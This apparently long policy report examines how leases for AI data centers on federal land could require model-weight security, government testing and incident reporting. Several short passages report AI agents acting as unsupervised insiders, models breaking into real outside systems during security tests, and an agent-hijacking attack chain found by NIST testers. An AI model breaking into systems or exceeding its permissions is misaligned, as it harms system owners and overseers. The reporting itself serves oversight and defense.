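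The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with the strictest set of measures in SP 800-53 and adding an *overlay*, a supplement that adapts a general standard to a particular kind of system. Its analysis covers only sites where one company owns and uses the whole cluster. A site like Paducah, where Brookfield would rent space to AI companies, is harder to secure because the landlord runs equipment that the tenant has to trust.

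### What the SL5 draft would require

A month later the task force published an overlay of this kind. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out 43 controls in 10 of the families NIST uses to organize security measures. They acknowledge help from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Its main use case is an AI company that has almost automated its own research. The company's best model may then be worth more for developing the next one than for serving customers, and a rival state would have a strong motive to steal or sabotage it.

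The central idea is the *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network inside a single building. It holds only the weights and the software needed to work with them. A physical device limits how fast data can leave, so even a thief who has beaten every other defense unnoticed can't get the weights out quickly.

If the device limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about six months. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take about six and a half weeks. The same link could carry around 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. The draft doesn't set the limit, because the right number depends on the size of the model and how soon the company would catch the thief.

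Other controls deal with code, people, buildings and equipment:

- Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave. Researchers can't write code there and try it out as they go.
- At least two authorized people must be present in the secure areas at all times. They belong to the top tier of a five-tier vetting system, and the company screens them again every 13 months.
- Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. These rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for their most sensitive information.
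- Metal enclosures around the computer racks weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.
- Each AI chip blocks the server it sits in from reading its memory, and encrypts what it sends to other chips.

The last requirement depends on chipmakers, who must add such features before a design goes to the factory. When the draft came out, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and chipmakers generally did not guarantee that their commercial chips would withstand physical attack.

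Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they started with facilities, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. They left most ordinary security measures to later versions of the standard. A company could therefore meet all 43 controls and still lack basic protections that any bank would have.

Version 0.1 also leaves important decisions to the company. The company decides which of its models are valuable enough to need SL5. Its own security chief certifies that the building meets the rules, and the draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Many controls also contain blanks for the company to fill in, including the speed limit on outgoing data. Leaving these decisions to the company is reasonable in a voluntary standard, since the company wants the protection and knows its own systems. An agency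 that copied the standard into a lease or other contract would have to fill in the blanks itself or approve the company's answers, and send its own inspectors.

A contract can't solve two of the remaining problems. Private background checks can't draw on everything a government investigation can, so the draft's vetting may not catch a well-prepared spy unless the government helps. Nobody has a reliable way to detect harmful material that an attacker has planted in training data. The draft calls for companies to screen the data and fund research, and a lease probably couldn't require more than that.

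### What NIST has written so far

NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less demanding. NIST published it on July 27, following the AI Action Plan's call for a standard. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance.

The paper divides the computing system into four zones: the chips, the data storage, the gateway for outside users, and the machines that manage everything else. It then covers threats that supercomputers don't face to the same degree. For example, a tenant on a shared chip might find traces of the previous tenant's data in its memory. An attacker can tamper with the low-level software that starts a server, and the changes may survive even if the operator replaces the disk. AI agents inside the data center can also act as insiders, because they work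 with real permissions and little supervision.

The draft's "possible solutions" to these threats are too general for an auditor to pass or fail a company on them. It says operators should log what users ask and what the models answer, check every user and device continually, use confidential computing, and have a person approve critical steps such as deploying a new model. It mentions that some high-security sites could limit the speed of outgoing data, but it doesn't tell them to.

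Its scope is also narrow, because Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort. Those are largely the subjects the SL5 draft puts first, so the two documents complement each other fairly well, but together they don't form a complete standard. The NIST document itself concludes that AI data centers lack established standards, guidelines and best practices.

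NIST took comments until September 25 and does not appear to have issued a final version. Compliance is voluntary, but that could change. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that SP 800-53 also began as NIST guidance, and federal contracts now require it.

Two other candidates came up at a workshop that NIST held on July 22 and 23. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the event as part of NIST's work on standards, and the organizers included CAISI and the Defense Department's supercomputing program. NIST's agenda lists Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presenting an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" and Jair Aguirre of RAND presenting an SL3 standard. Neither organization appears to have published its text. Tomlinson also coauthored the NIST draft, which leaves the security of the building and staff to a wider effort, and CAISI's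 framework may turn out to be that effort.

An SL3 standard would probably be the easiest to put in a contract. Experts disagree less about SL3 than about the levels above it, the leading companies may be close to it already, and an auditor can check most of its measures. But SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and the government wants a bargain to prevent theft by foreign states. SL3 would make some of those states' methods harder, such as bribing an engineer, but it wouldn't reliably stop a determined intelligence agency.

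There is also the framework that Congress ordered from the Defense Department for its AI suppliers, which has no deadline.

### What can't wait for the standard

The parts of a data center differ in how hard they are to change later.

| Part of the site | Example | When it becomes costly to change |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielded walls without gaps; entrances with two interlocking doors | Once construction starts |
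| Data links | One controlled exit for data; cables in alarmed conduit | Mostly once construction starts |
| Chips | Memory that the server can't read | Once the chipmaker settles the design, with a new chance at each replacement |
| Staff | Vetting and two-person rules | Months before the site needs them |
| Software | Signed code and strict access rules | Later than the rest, though rewriting training software is slow |

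AI chips last about four years, so a site with a 25-year Army lease would go through about six generations of them, and a contract could require better protection at each replacement. The building would stay in place throughout the lease. If its walls went up without shielding in 2028, the operator would have to remove working equipment to add it later, and would lose revenue every day the hall was closed.

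Shielding could be a large job even when planned in advance. Every chip that trains the model handles its weights, so most of the computers at a training site would belong inside a Weight Enclave. Foxconn counts more than 3,500 racks in a 1 GW site, and the SL5 draft would put a shielded enclosure around every rack that processes a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure how much shielding a rack needs and whether an enclave requires its own building, its own room or only its own racks, so a builder can't price the work yet.

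The standards will arrive late for the current round of leases. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that the measures in RAND's 2024 study could take five years to put in place. That would be 2029, the end of the task force's target range. Bids to the Army are due in January 2027, so it can't wait for a complete standard without delaying its program.

The part that can't wait has the most mature rules. Builders have used ICD 705 for secure government rooms since it was issued in 2010. The task force thinks it may need an update for AI data centers, because their cooling pipes and power lines pass through walls in many more places than an office's. But an agency could already require ICD 705 in a lease and list the exceptions.

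### Three ways to write the clause

The first option is a fixed standard. The lease would name one version of one document, such as RAND's SL3 standard once it is available, and the company would have to meet it for the length of the lease. Everyone would know what they were agreeing to, so the company could estimate the cost, its lenders could check the estimate, and an auditor could say clearly whether the company meets the standard.

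Attackers keep learning, so a security standard set in 2027 may be weak by 2032, when most of an Army lease would still remain. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use in an attack has dropped sharply since 2018, and that AI is making attacks cheaper and faster to develop.

The second option is to require whatever version is current. If CAISI publishes a standard and then revises it, the company's obligations change too. Federal contractors already face something like this, since SP 800-53 is in its fifth revision. But a company that has spent $40 billion on a site can't easily leave if the new rules are unreasonable, and it will worry that a future administration could use a "security update" to punish it or to add unrelated demands. It will either refuse the clause or ask for much faster power and permits in return.

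A few limits would make the second option easier for the company to accept. The lease could give the company a year to meet each new version of the standard, cap what it has to spend on upgrades, and let it take disputes to an independent engineer. Changes to the building could wait for the next major renovation, unless the company agreed to make them sooner. These limits would also slow the response to a new threat, so the lease would need an exception for emergencies.

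Under the third option, the company would build a site that it can upgrade to a high security level within a set time. The task force thinks about SL5 this way. Its aim, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, is to let companies activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The company would build the walls that level requires, leave room for the extra equipment, vet a core group of staff, and keep an approved plan for the switch. Until the switch, its researchers could work under lighter rules.

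That saves money because the slowdown in research is the largest cost in the previous section's example. If the strict rules applied for only two of the five years, the head start the company needs to break even would fall from a little over nine months to about six.

However, the task force lets the company decide when to make the switch, and the company might put it off while its competitors are racing ahead. A lease could give the decision to the government, or tie it to a model's results in a test for dangerous capabilities. Six months is also a long time to be exposed, because a foreign agency could copy the weights before the upgrade is finished, and the upgrade wouldn't undo the theft.

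Inspectors will find it hard to tell whether a company can keep such a promise until it is tested. A company could show them an impressive plan and then discover that the specialist equipment has a two-year waiting list. The agency should require a rehearsal, in which the company converts one hall within the agreed time and a red team then attacks it. The agency could hold back part of the site until the company passes.

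| Type of clause | Main advantage | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | The company knows the cost before signing | It goes out of date | A minimum level on opening day |
| Standard to be updated | It keeps up with attackers | The company can't predict its obligations | Software, staff and each new generation of chips |
| Design that can be upgraded | Research slows only when the threat justifies it | The upgrade may come late or fail | The building and data links |

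An agency could combine these approaches by setting a fixed minimum around SL3, requiring a building that can support SL5, and letting the rules on software and staff change with notice. This is more complicated than a single standard, but each requirement would apply when the company can most easily meet it.

### Is SL5 out of reach?

One objection is that a contract shouldn't require something impossible. In 2024 RAND itself wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. A company that signed a lease requiring SL5 would either break it or pretend to comply.

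The objection has weakened since then. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that companies can build SL5 sites with proven technology if the sites only run finished models. Its design splits the system into separate parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices that let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended.

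These data centers would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out many other uses. Frontier training is a poor fit for fixed software because researchers change the code all the time. So the objection still holds for the sites that matter most here, and an agency signing a lease in 2027 shouldn't expect SL5 training when the site opens.

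A contract could still call for preparation for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national program of work on hardware, software, staff and facilities so that the government and companies have the option of using SL5. Data centers built without the right walls would not be able to use the results.

Reaching only SL4 would still be useful. By RAND's definitions, SL4 should stop the kind of operation that leading intelligence agencies can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is needed against top-priority operations, of which even the most capable states mount only a handful. A company at SL4 would therefore force a foreign government to use one of those few operations on its model. The government might well decide that a frontier model is worth it, but it would have to give up another target.

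### Would the rules slow research?

Some of the strongest supporters of SL5 think strict security measures would make AI companies less productive. In 2025 Thiergart argued that strict government-style separation, in which each person knows only one part of a project, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for these companies. US security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data center in the desert.

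The March 2026 draft tries to avoid these problems by applying the strictest rules to only a small part of the work. Researchers could work from secure offices in San Francisco, connected to the data center by encrypted links. They could quickly try out new code on the wider SL5 network, as long as the code ran in a confined environment and didn't touch the weights directly. The private vetting system would replace clearances, so a company could keep its foreign staff.

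Some drawbacks remain. A researcher who wants to look inside a frontier model would have to submit code for testing and signing, wait, and start again if the code has a bug. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, because the enclaves can't have a direct network connection and large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft's speculative solution is to train at each site separately and carry the updates between them once a day.

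No one knows how much all these measures would slow a company. RAND's experts disagreed most about the ones that would hurt productivity, both on how burdensome they would be and on whether they were needed. Some thought a limit on outgoing data would hardly affect legitimate work, while others expected severe harm. Better tools would help, because researchers who can run experiments through a well-designed interface have less need to work with the weights directly.

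A looser rule might have a drawback, since weights aren't the only thing worth stealing. An idea that makes training much cheaper may fit in a few lines of code, and RAND notes that a spy can pick one up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop that. The SL5 draft lets a company choose stricter building rules to protect research ideas as well as weights, but those rules apply to the offices where people talk and would disrupt their work the most. A lease that covered only the weights would be easier to accept but would leave the ideas unprotected.

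## What would evaluation access and reporting add?

Securing a model's weights can protect them from theft, but the government needs testing to learn what the model can do. The leading US AI companies already let government staff test their models without getting land or power in return, so a site agreement that only repeated these voluntary commitments would add little. It could add more by making access mandatory, starting it earlier, and requiring companies to report stolen weights, which US law mostly doesn't do.

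### Testing without a bargain

The AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated both. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, because a model's refusals can hide its ability to help build a weapon.

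Government testers can find problems that a company has missed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's work with NIST found two new flaws in OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's engineers first thought other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker, but researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI systems. This combination could have let an attacker control the computers an agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

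The public sees little of this work. In 2024 the institute published results from pre-release tests it ran with its British counterpart. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The model assessments NIST has listed since then are of Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI can test these without an agreement because their makers have released them.

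CAISI is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It hired and lost two directors in 2026, one within days, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently begun supervising it informally. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered the government in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", though the older name is still more familiar.

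### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a second route to testing, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, describes how it works:

1. An AI company asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model".
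2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests, and the NSA's director makes the final decision.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model next.

Every step is voluntary for the company. The order also states that its section on these models doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

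The test for coverage concerns only hacking. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a biological virus would apparently not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order gives officials no deadline for answering a company. Because the threshold is secret, a company also has little chance of contesting a decision.

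The White House said it had finished the detailed framework by its early August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Only participating companies would see the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

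According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, limits which employees can access a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how well it works or how many models have gone through it.

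The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements. On September 29 it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News found that his administration hadn't said how it would check on them. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so at least three offices now have some claim to this work.

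Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the voluntary system's review periods and trusted-partner tier could become expectations that companies feel they have to meet. If that happens, a lease condition on pre-release testing would change very little.

### From a promise to a duty

Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, but the company decided when to restore access.

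A lease could penalize a company that refuses to let its models be evaluated. It would have to settle the details that Biden's evaluation memorandum left open, including whether testers can use a version without safeguards. The penalty should also be one that an agency would impose. Withholding the next building plot might be a believable threat, but closing a $47 billion data center over a late test is not.

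The company would want the government to have a duty too. If the testers don't finish within 30 days, the company should be free to release the model. Because the testing office has had three names in less than two years, the lease should refer to whichever office the government designates.

### Earlier access

Testing just before release misses some of the danger. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during the company's own security tests. A model that is never sold can also do harm or be worth stealing. A company that keeps its best model for its own research, as in the SL5 draft's main case, might never release it, in which case a 30-day period before release would never begin.

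A site agreement could therefore give testers access to a model at agreed points in training, and again before the company starts relying on it for its own research. CAISI's agreements have already covered some unreleased models, but the companies choose which ones. However, partly trained models are harder to assess. A model may do badly on a test in March and well in May after the company has trained it to use tools, so an early result could give false reassurance.

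Notice before a large training run would help the testers plan. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required reports on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A 1 GW site would pass that threshold in about four days, assuming it holds 700,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That chip count is half the Institute for Progress's, to leave power for other equipment. A better trigger would be any run that uses more than, say, a quarter of the site for a month.

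On-site inspectors are the most intrusive option. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every operating US nuclear plant. At a data center, inspectors could check who enters the secure areas, whether the data link's speed limit is in place, and whether power use is consistent with the company's declared training runs. They couldn't tell what a model can do by looking at the hardware. They would mostly enforce weight security, and each would be another person a foreign agency could try to recruit.

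| Addition | Staff needed | Clearances | Computing | Does CAISI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to allow tests before release | A team for each major model | For tests involving weapons or hacking | Mostly the company's | Largely, since it does this work already |
| Access during training or internal use | The same teams, several times a year | More, since threat intelligence would guide the tests | Mostly the company's | Probably not enough staff |
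| Notice of large training runs | A few analysts | Few | Almost none | Yes |
| On-site inspectors | At least two per site | For nearly everyone | None | No |

If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Two inspectors at each of ten sites would use half the budget. One rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, at Foxconn's price of $9.1 million, would use nearly all of it.

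The lease should therefore require the company to supply the computing. This is also safer, because testers can send questions into an isolated network and read the answers while the weights stay in the building. Testers would need some assurance that they were testing the real model. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether the company later released a different version, although companies often keep adjusting a model until the last moment.

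Clearances are a separate problem. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, but CAISI's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations. It would have to borrow people from the NSA or the national laboratories for classified ones.

Another source of staff is the federally funded research centers that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed using them as independent assessors under the June order. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation mainly objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with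 no outside check for mistakes. A company might accept a binding duty more readily if a third party did the testing, though the extra step would take time.

### Reports, from the easiest to the hardest

Reporting needs much less from the government than testing does. It also covers things that no model test would find, such as a theft.

| Report | Burden on the company | Main use | Who already requires something similar |
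|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Low | Spotting foreign influence | Host agencies at Savannah River and Oak Ridge, for foreign ties |
| Large training runs | Low | Planning tests | The EU, for models sold there |
| Security incidents | Low until something happens | Warning other companies and limiting the damage | California, the EU and, for listed companies, US securities rules, all with gaps |
| Hardware inventory | Moderate | Noticing missing chips; estimating the largest possible training run | No general US rule for domestic sites |
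| Test results | High | Judging the danger from a model | California and the EU, in part |

The biggest gap in current reporting rules is the theft of model weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and a foreign agency that quietly copied a model would probably cause neither within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting in January 2027. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, a test meant to protect investors.

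EU law comes closer. The AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice under the Act gives its signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. But those reports go to EU authorities, and nothing guarantees that the NSA would learn of a theft from a site in Kentucky.

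A single lease clause could close that gap by requiring the company to report any suspected copying of model weights within 72 hours. The clause should explicitly name checkpoints, since existing security standards overlook them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and officials. A lease should cover both, because a warning about a failed attempt could still help the company's competitors, even though a report after a theft may be too late for the victim.

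The reports also have to reach someone who can use them. A notice that someone copied a checkpoint should go directly to the NSA or the FBI, because an Army base commander has no use for it. The host agency needs to know only that the company has complied.

Federal land programs already screen investors, so a new duty to report them would add little on federal land. Training notices would take little extra work for any company that sells its models in Europe, because the AI Act already requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. The 1 GW site above would perform that many in about ten hours.

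A hardware inventory takes more work because chips constantly fail and get replaced. A spy who obtained it would also know what to target, so the government would have to protect it. Its best use may be as a check on the other reports. For example, an official could question a company that declared no large training run while most of its newest chips were working together for two months.

Test results are the most sensitive because a detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack is itself dangerous and can reveal how the company trains its models. SB 53 already requires large AI companies to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. Officials could use a lease to ask for the full versions, but they would learn more by testing a few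 models themselves than by reading every report the company writes.

### Do model rules belong in a lease?

Many lawyers would say that evaluation and reporting requirements don't belong in a lease. A lease deals with land, buildings and rent, and a model's ability to write malware doesn't depend on where it runs. The officials who manage military property have no expertise in AI, and a rule written into a 25-year lease could stay in force after the methods for building models had changed several times. Two companies with equally dangerous models would also face different rules because one of them rents from the Army.

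A lease could also give an agency too much power over a company it is quarreling with. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. If the Army, which is part of the same department, were Anthropic's landlord and had a right to inspect its models, the company would have good reason to fear a failed inspection whenever it disagreed with the department.

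A contract can bind a company where no statute does. Congress has not passed a general testing law, and testers gained access to OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. A company that signs a lease also consents, but it can't withdraw as easily. The government already sets cybersecurity rules for its suppliers through contracts.

Keeping the lease text short can meet most of the practical objections. The lease could require the company, and any tenant that trains frontier models there, to hold a current testing agreement with the federal evaluator. The technical details would go in that agreement, which specialists could revise every year or two. The lease could also let the host agency learn only whether the agreement is in force, and send disputes to an arbitrator. These limits would give a hostile agency much less leverage, though the rules would remain uneven until Congress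 passed a law covering everyone.

### Would the June order forbid it?

The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 probably wouldn't stop an agency from adding such a term. It limits only what that section of the order authorizes, not the powers an agency has under other laws. A company that turned down the lease could still train and release its models, so the term would not work as a license.

But the agency couldn't rely on the order for its authority either. It would have to show that its leasing law allows the term, and Biden's order never identified a law that did. An administration that put the disclaimer in its own order and then praised self-policing might also tell its agencies not to try imposing the term.

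A term that requires a company to give testers 30 days with a model would leave the release decision with the company, but a term that requires it to wait for the government's approval would amount to preclearance. The company could fairly object that the president had disclaimed preclearance. The same demand would be even weaker as a condition of an air or water permit, because an agency generally has to grant a permit to anyone who meets the legal requirements, and no environmental law mentions testing AI models.

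## Can a condition on one site protect a model used at many?

A condition on one data center protects a model only while the model stays there. A commercial model doesn't stay in one place for long, because the company has to copy the weights to every data center that runs the model for customers. Staff also work with the model from offices that the lease doesn't cover, and the company that signs the lease may not own any weights.

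### From training to customers

Suppose an AI company trains its next model at a federal site whose lease requires strong weight security.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Does the site's condition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | On the site's chips and in its checkpoints | Yes |
| Training shared with other campuses | At each campus | Only to the copy at the federal site |
| Experiments and further training | Often on separate research clusters | Only to work done at the federal site |
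| Daily work by staff | In a data center, but staff reach them from offices and laptops | To the site's end of the connection |
| Serving customers | In many data centers with several owners | Only to copies still at the federal site |

Companies already spread training over several campuses. Anthropic describes Project Rainier, which it runs with Amazon, as one cluster across multiple US data centers. In the simplest arrangement, each campus holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges updates with the others. A thief could then steal the same weights from another campus instead of the federal site.

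A condition on the data center can partly protect against attacks that come through the offices. For example, it could require the data center to reject any command that would copy the weights out, whoever sends it. But if a hacker takes over an engineer's laptop and sends only requests the engineer is allowed to make, those requests are hard to distinguish from the engineer's own.

Once the company releases the model, a condition on one site no longer covers most copies of it, because every group of chips that answers requests needs its own copy of the weights. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and sells access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also rents capacity from SpaceX and has built software that decides which work to run on which supplier's chips, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567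 billion on compute*. If each rack held one copy, a 1 GW site like the one Foxconn priced would hold more than 3,500 copies.

The company may not control the machines that hold these copies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud partner hosts a model, the AI company may be unable to move the partner's computing capacity to other work.

Biden's order covered weights "developed" at a federal site as well as those stored there, so a lawyer could have argued that the security obligation applied to a model trained at the site wherever it went. But the order gave officials no clear way to inspect a private data center. If a lease's security terms are meant to follow the weights, the lease should state this and provide for inspections.

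Suppose a model's weights are stored at 21 sites, and each site has an independent 3 percent chance each year of having them stolen. The chance of a theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.97²¹, or about 47 percent a year. If strict security at the training site cuts the risk there to 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 46 percent. Before release, when the training site may hold the only copy, the same measures would cut the overall risk from 3 percent to 1 percent.

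These percentages are invented. Real sites aren't independent, since one stolen password might open several of them, and a skilled attacker would look for the weakest site instead of choosing at random. For both reasons, securing one site does less to protect a model after its release. It mainly helps protect unreleased models, which may also be the ones a foreign state most wants.

### Who counts as an insider?

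A company that puts weights on a partner's machines also has to decide how far to trust the partner's staff. Anthropic had promised to protect some models to its own "ASL-3" security standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, because senior executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give a team of spies physical access to the machines running Claude.

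Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments. But under its policy at the time, Anthropic did not promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people with access to systems that process the weights. Another Anthropic employee thought this could include people at the cloud companies. Habryka replied that this would widen the exception from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorized access to the weights.

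Habryka considered such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A foreign agency recruiting a cloud company's technician seems more plausible. In either case, a lease that requires protection against "insiders" should state whether that includes the landlord's guards, the cloud company's engineers and the people who repair the chips.

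### When the leaseholder has no model

The NNSA is negotiating a lease at Savannah River with Amentum, an engineering contractor. Neither has named an AI company that will use the data center. If the lease required Amentum to protect only its own model weights, the requirement would have no effect, because Amentum wouldn't have any.

This arrangement is common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic has also started Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic rents the computing capacity. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A fourth company may be involved if a cloud provider owns the chips and rents them to the AI company.

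The NNSA could pass its terms down this chain in four steps:

1. The lease sets security requirements for any frontier model weights on the site, whoever owns them.
2. Amentum agrees not to admit a tenant that trains or runs such a model until the tenant has accepted the same requirements and the NNSA has approved it.
3. The tenant signs a short agreement with the NNSA itself. Otherwise the agency might have to go through Amentum to enforce the terms, since a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it.
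4. The tenant requires the same of any cloud provider or contractor that can reach the weights.

The agreements also have to divide the security work. Amentum could handle the walls, guards, visitor records and cooling controls, and the AI company could handle its software, its passwords and the staff who can use the weights. Each would need to know what the other was doing, because an attacker could enter through the cooling system and move on to the AI company's computers.

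Data-center developers already have reasons to write contracts like this. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises them to allocate security obligations by contract and check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they will use the chips for. The advice is mainly about foreign adversaries and export controls, but a developer that screens tenants for those reasons could also ask how they protect model weights.

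Penalties are harder to pass down to tenants. If the NNSA could cancel the whole lease because a tenant left a checkpoint on a poorly guarded server, lenders would hesitate to finance the building. A better penalty would bar that tenant from keeping frontier weights on the site until it fixed the problem. Amentum could still lose rent, so it would have a reason to choose tenants carefully.

The tenant's late arrival has one advantage for the government, which could check or update security terms during the lease. Amentum's lease would come in phases, so the NNSA could check the tenant agreements before releasing land for the next phase. Tenants may also change more often than leaseholders. If each stayed for five years, as in Anthropic's arrangement, a 25-year Army lease would have five tenants, and each new agreement could include the latest security requirements.

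### How much computing could federal sites hold?

The announced federal projects add up to about 13 GW: 10 GW at Portsmouth, 1.8 GW at Paducah, 1 GW at Savannah River and 0.17 GW at Townsite in Nevada. This total excludes land offered by the Army, the Air Force and Idaho National Laboratory, which have not given a total capacity.

That looks like a lot compared with today's totals. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, a few of them abroad, have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Five leading AI companies together used about 6.7 GW at the end of 2025, assuming the other four got as much computing per watt as OpenAI did.

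But none of the 13 GW is running yet, and companies are building much faster elsewhere. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of US data centers of all kinds in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The total capacity of announced US projects had grown by 101 GW in about seven months, nearly eight times the capacity of all the federal projects.

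Converting this to a share of frontier computing takes some guesswork. Epoch AI finds that frontier companies probably use less than half of AI computing now, but that their share may grow a lot within a few years. The 2035 estimates below assume that two-thirds of US capacity is for AI, that frontier companies use half of that AI capacity, and that they rent every federal gigawatt.

| Case | Federal capacity | US total | Federal share |
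|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers today | 0 | Very roughly 35 GW | 0% |
| All data centers, 2035 | 13 GW | 194 GW | 7% |
| Frontier companies, 2035 | 13 GW | 65 GW | 20% |
| The same, without Portsmouth | 3 GW | 65 GW | 5% |
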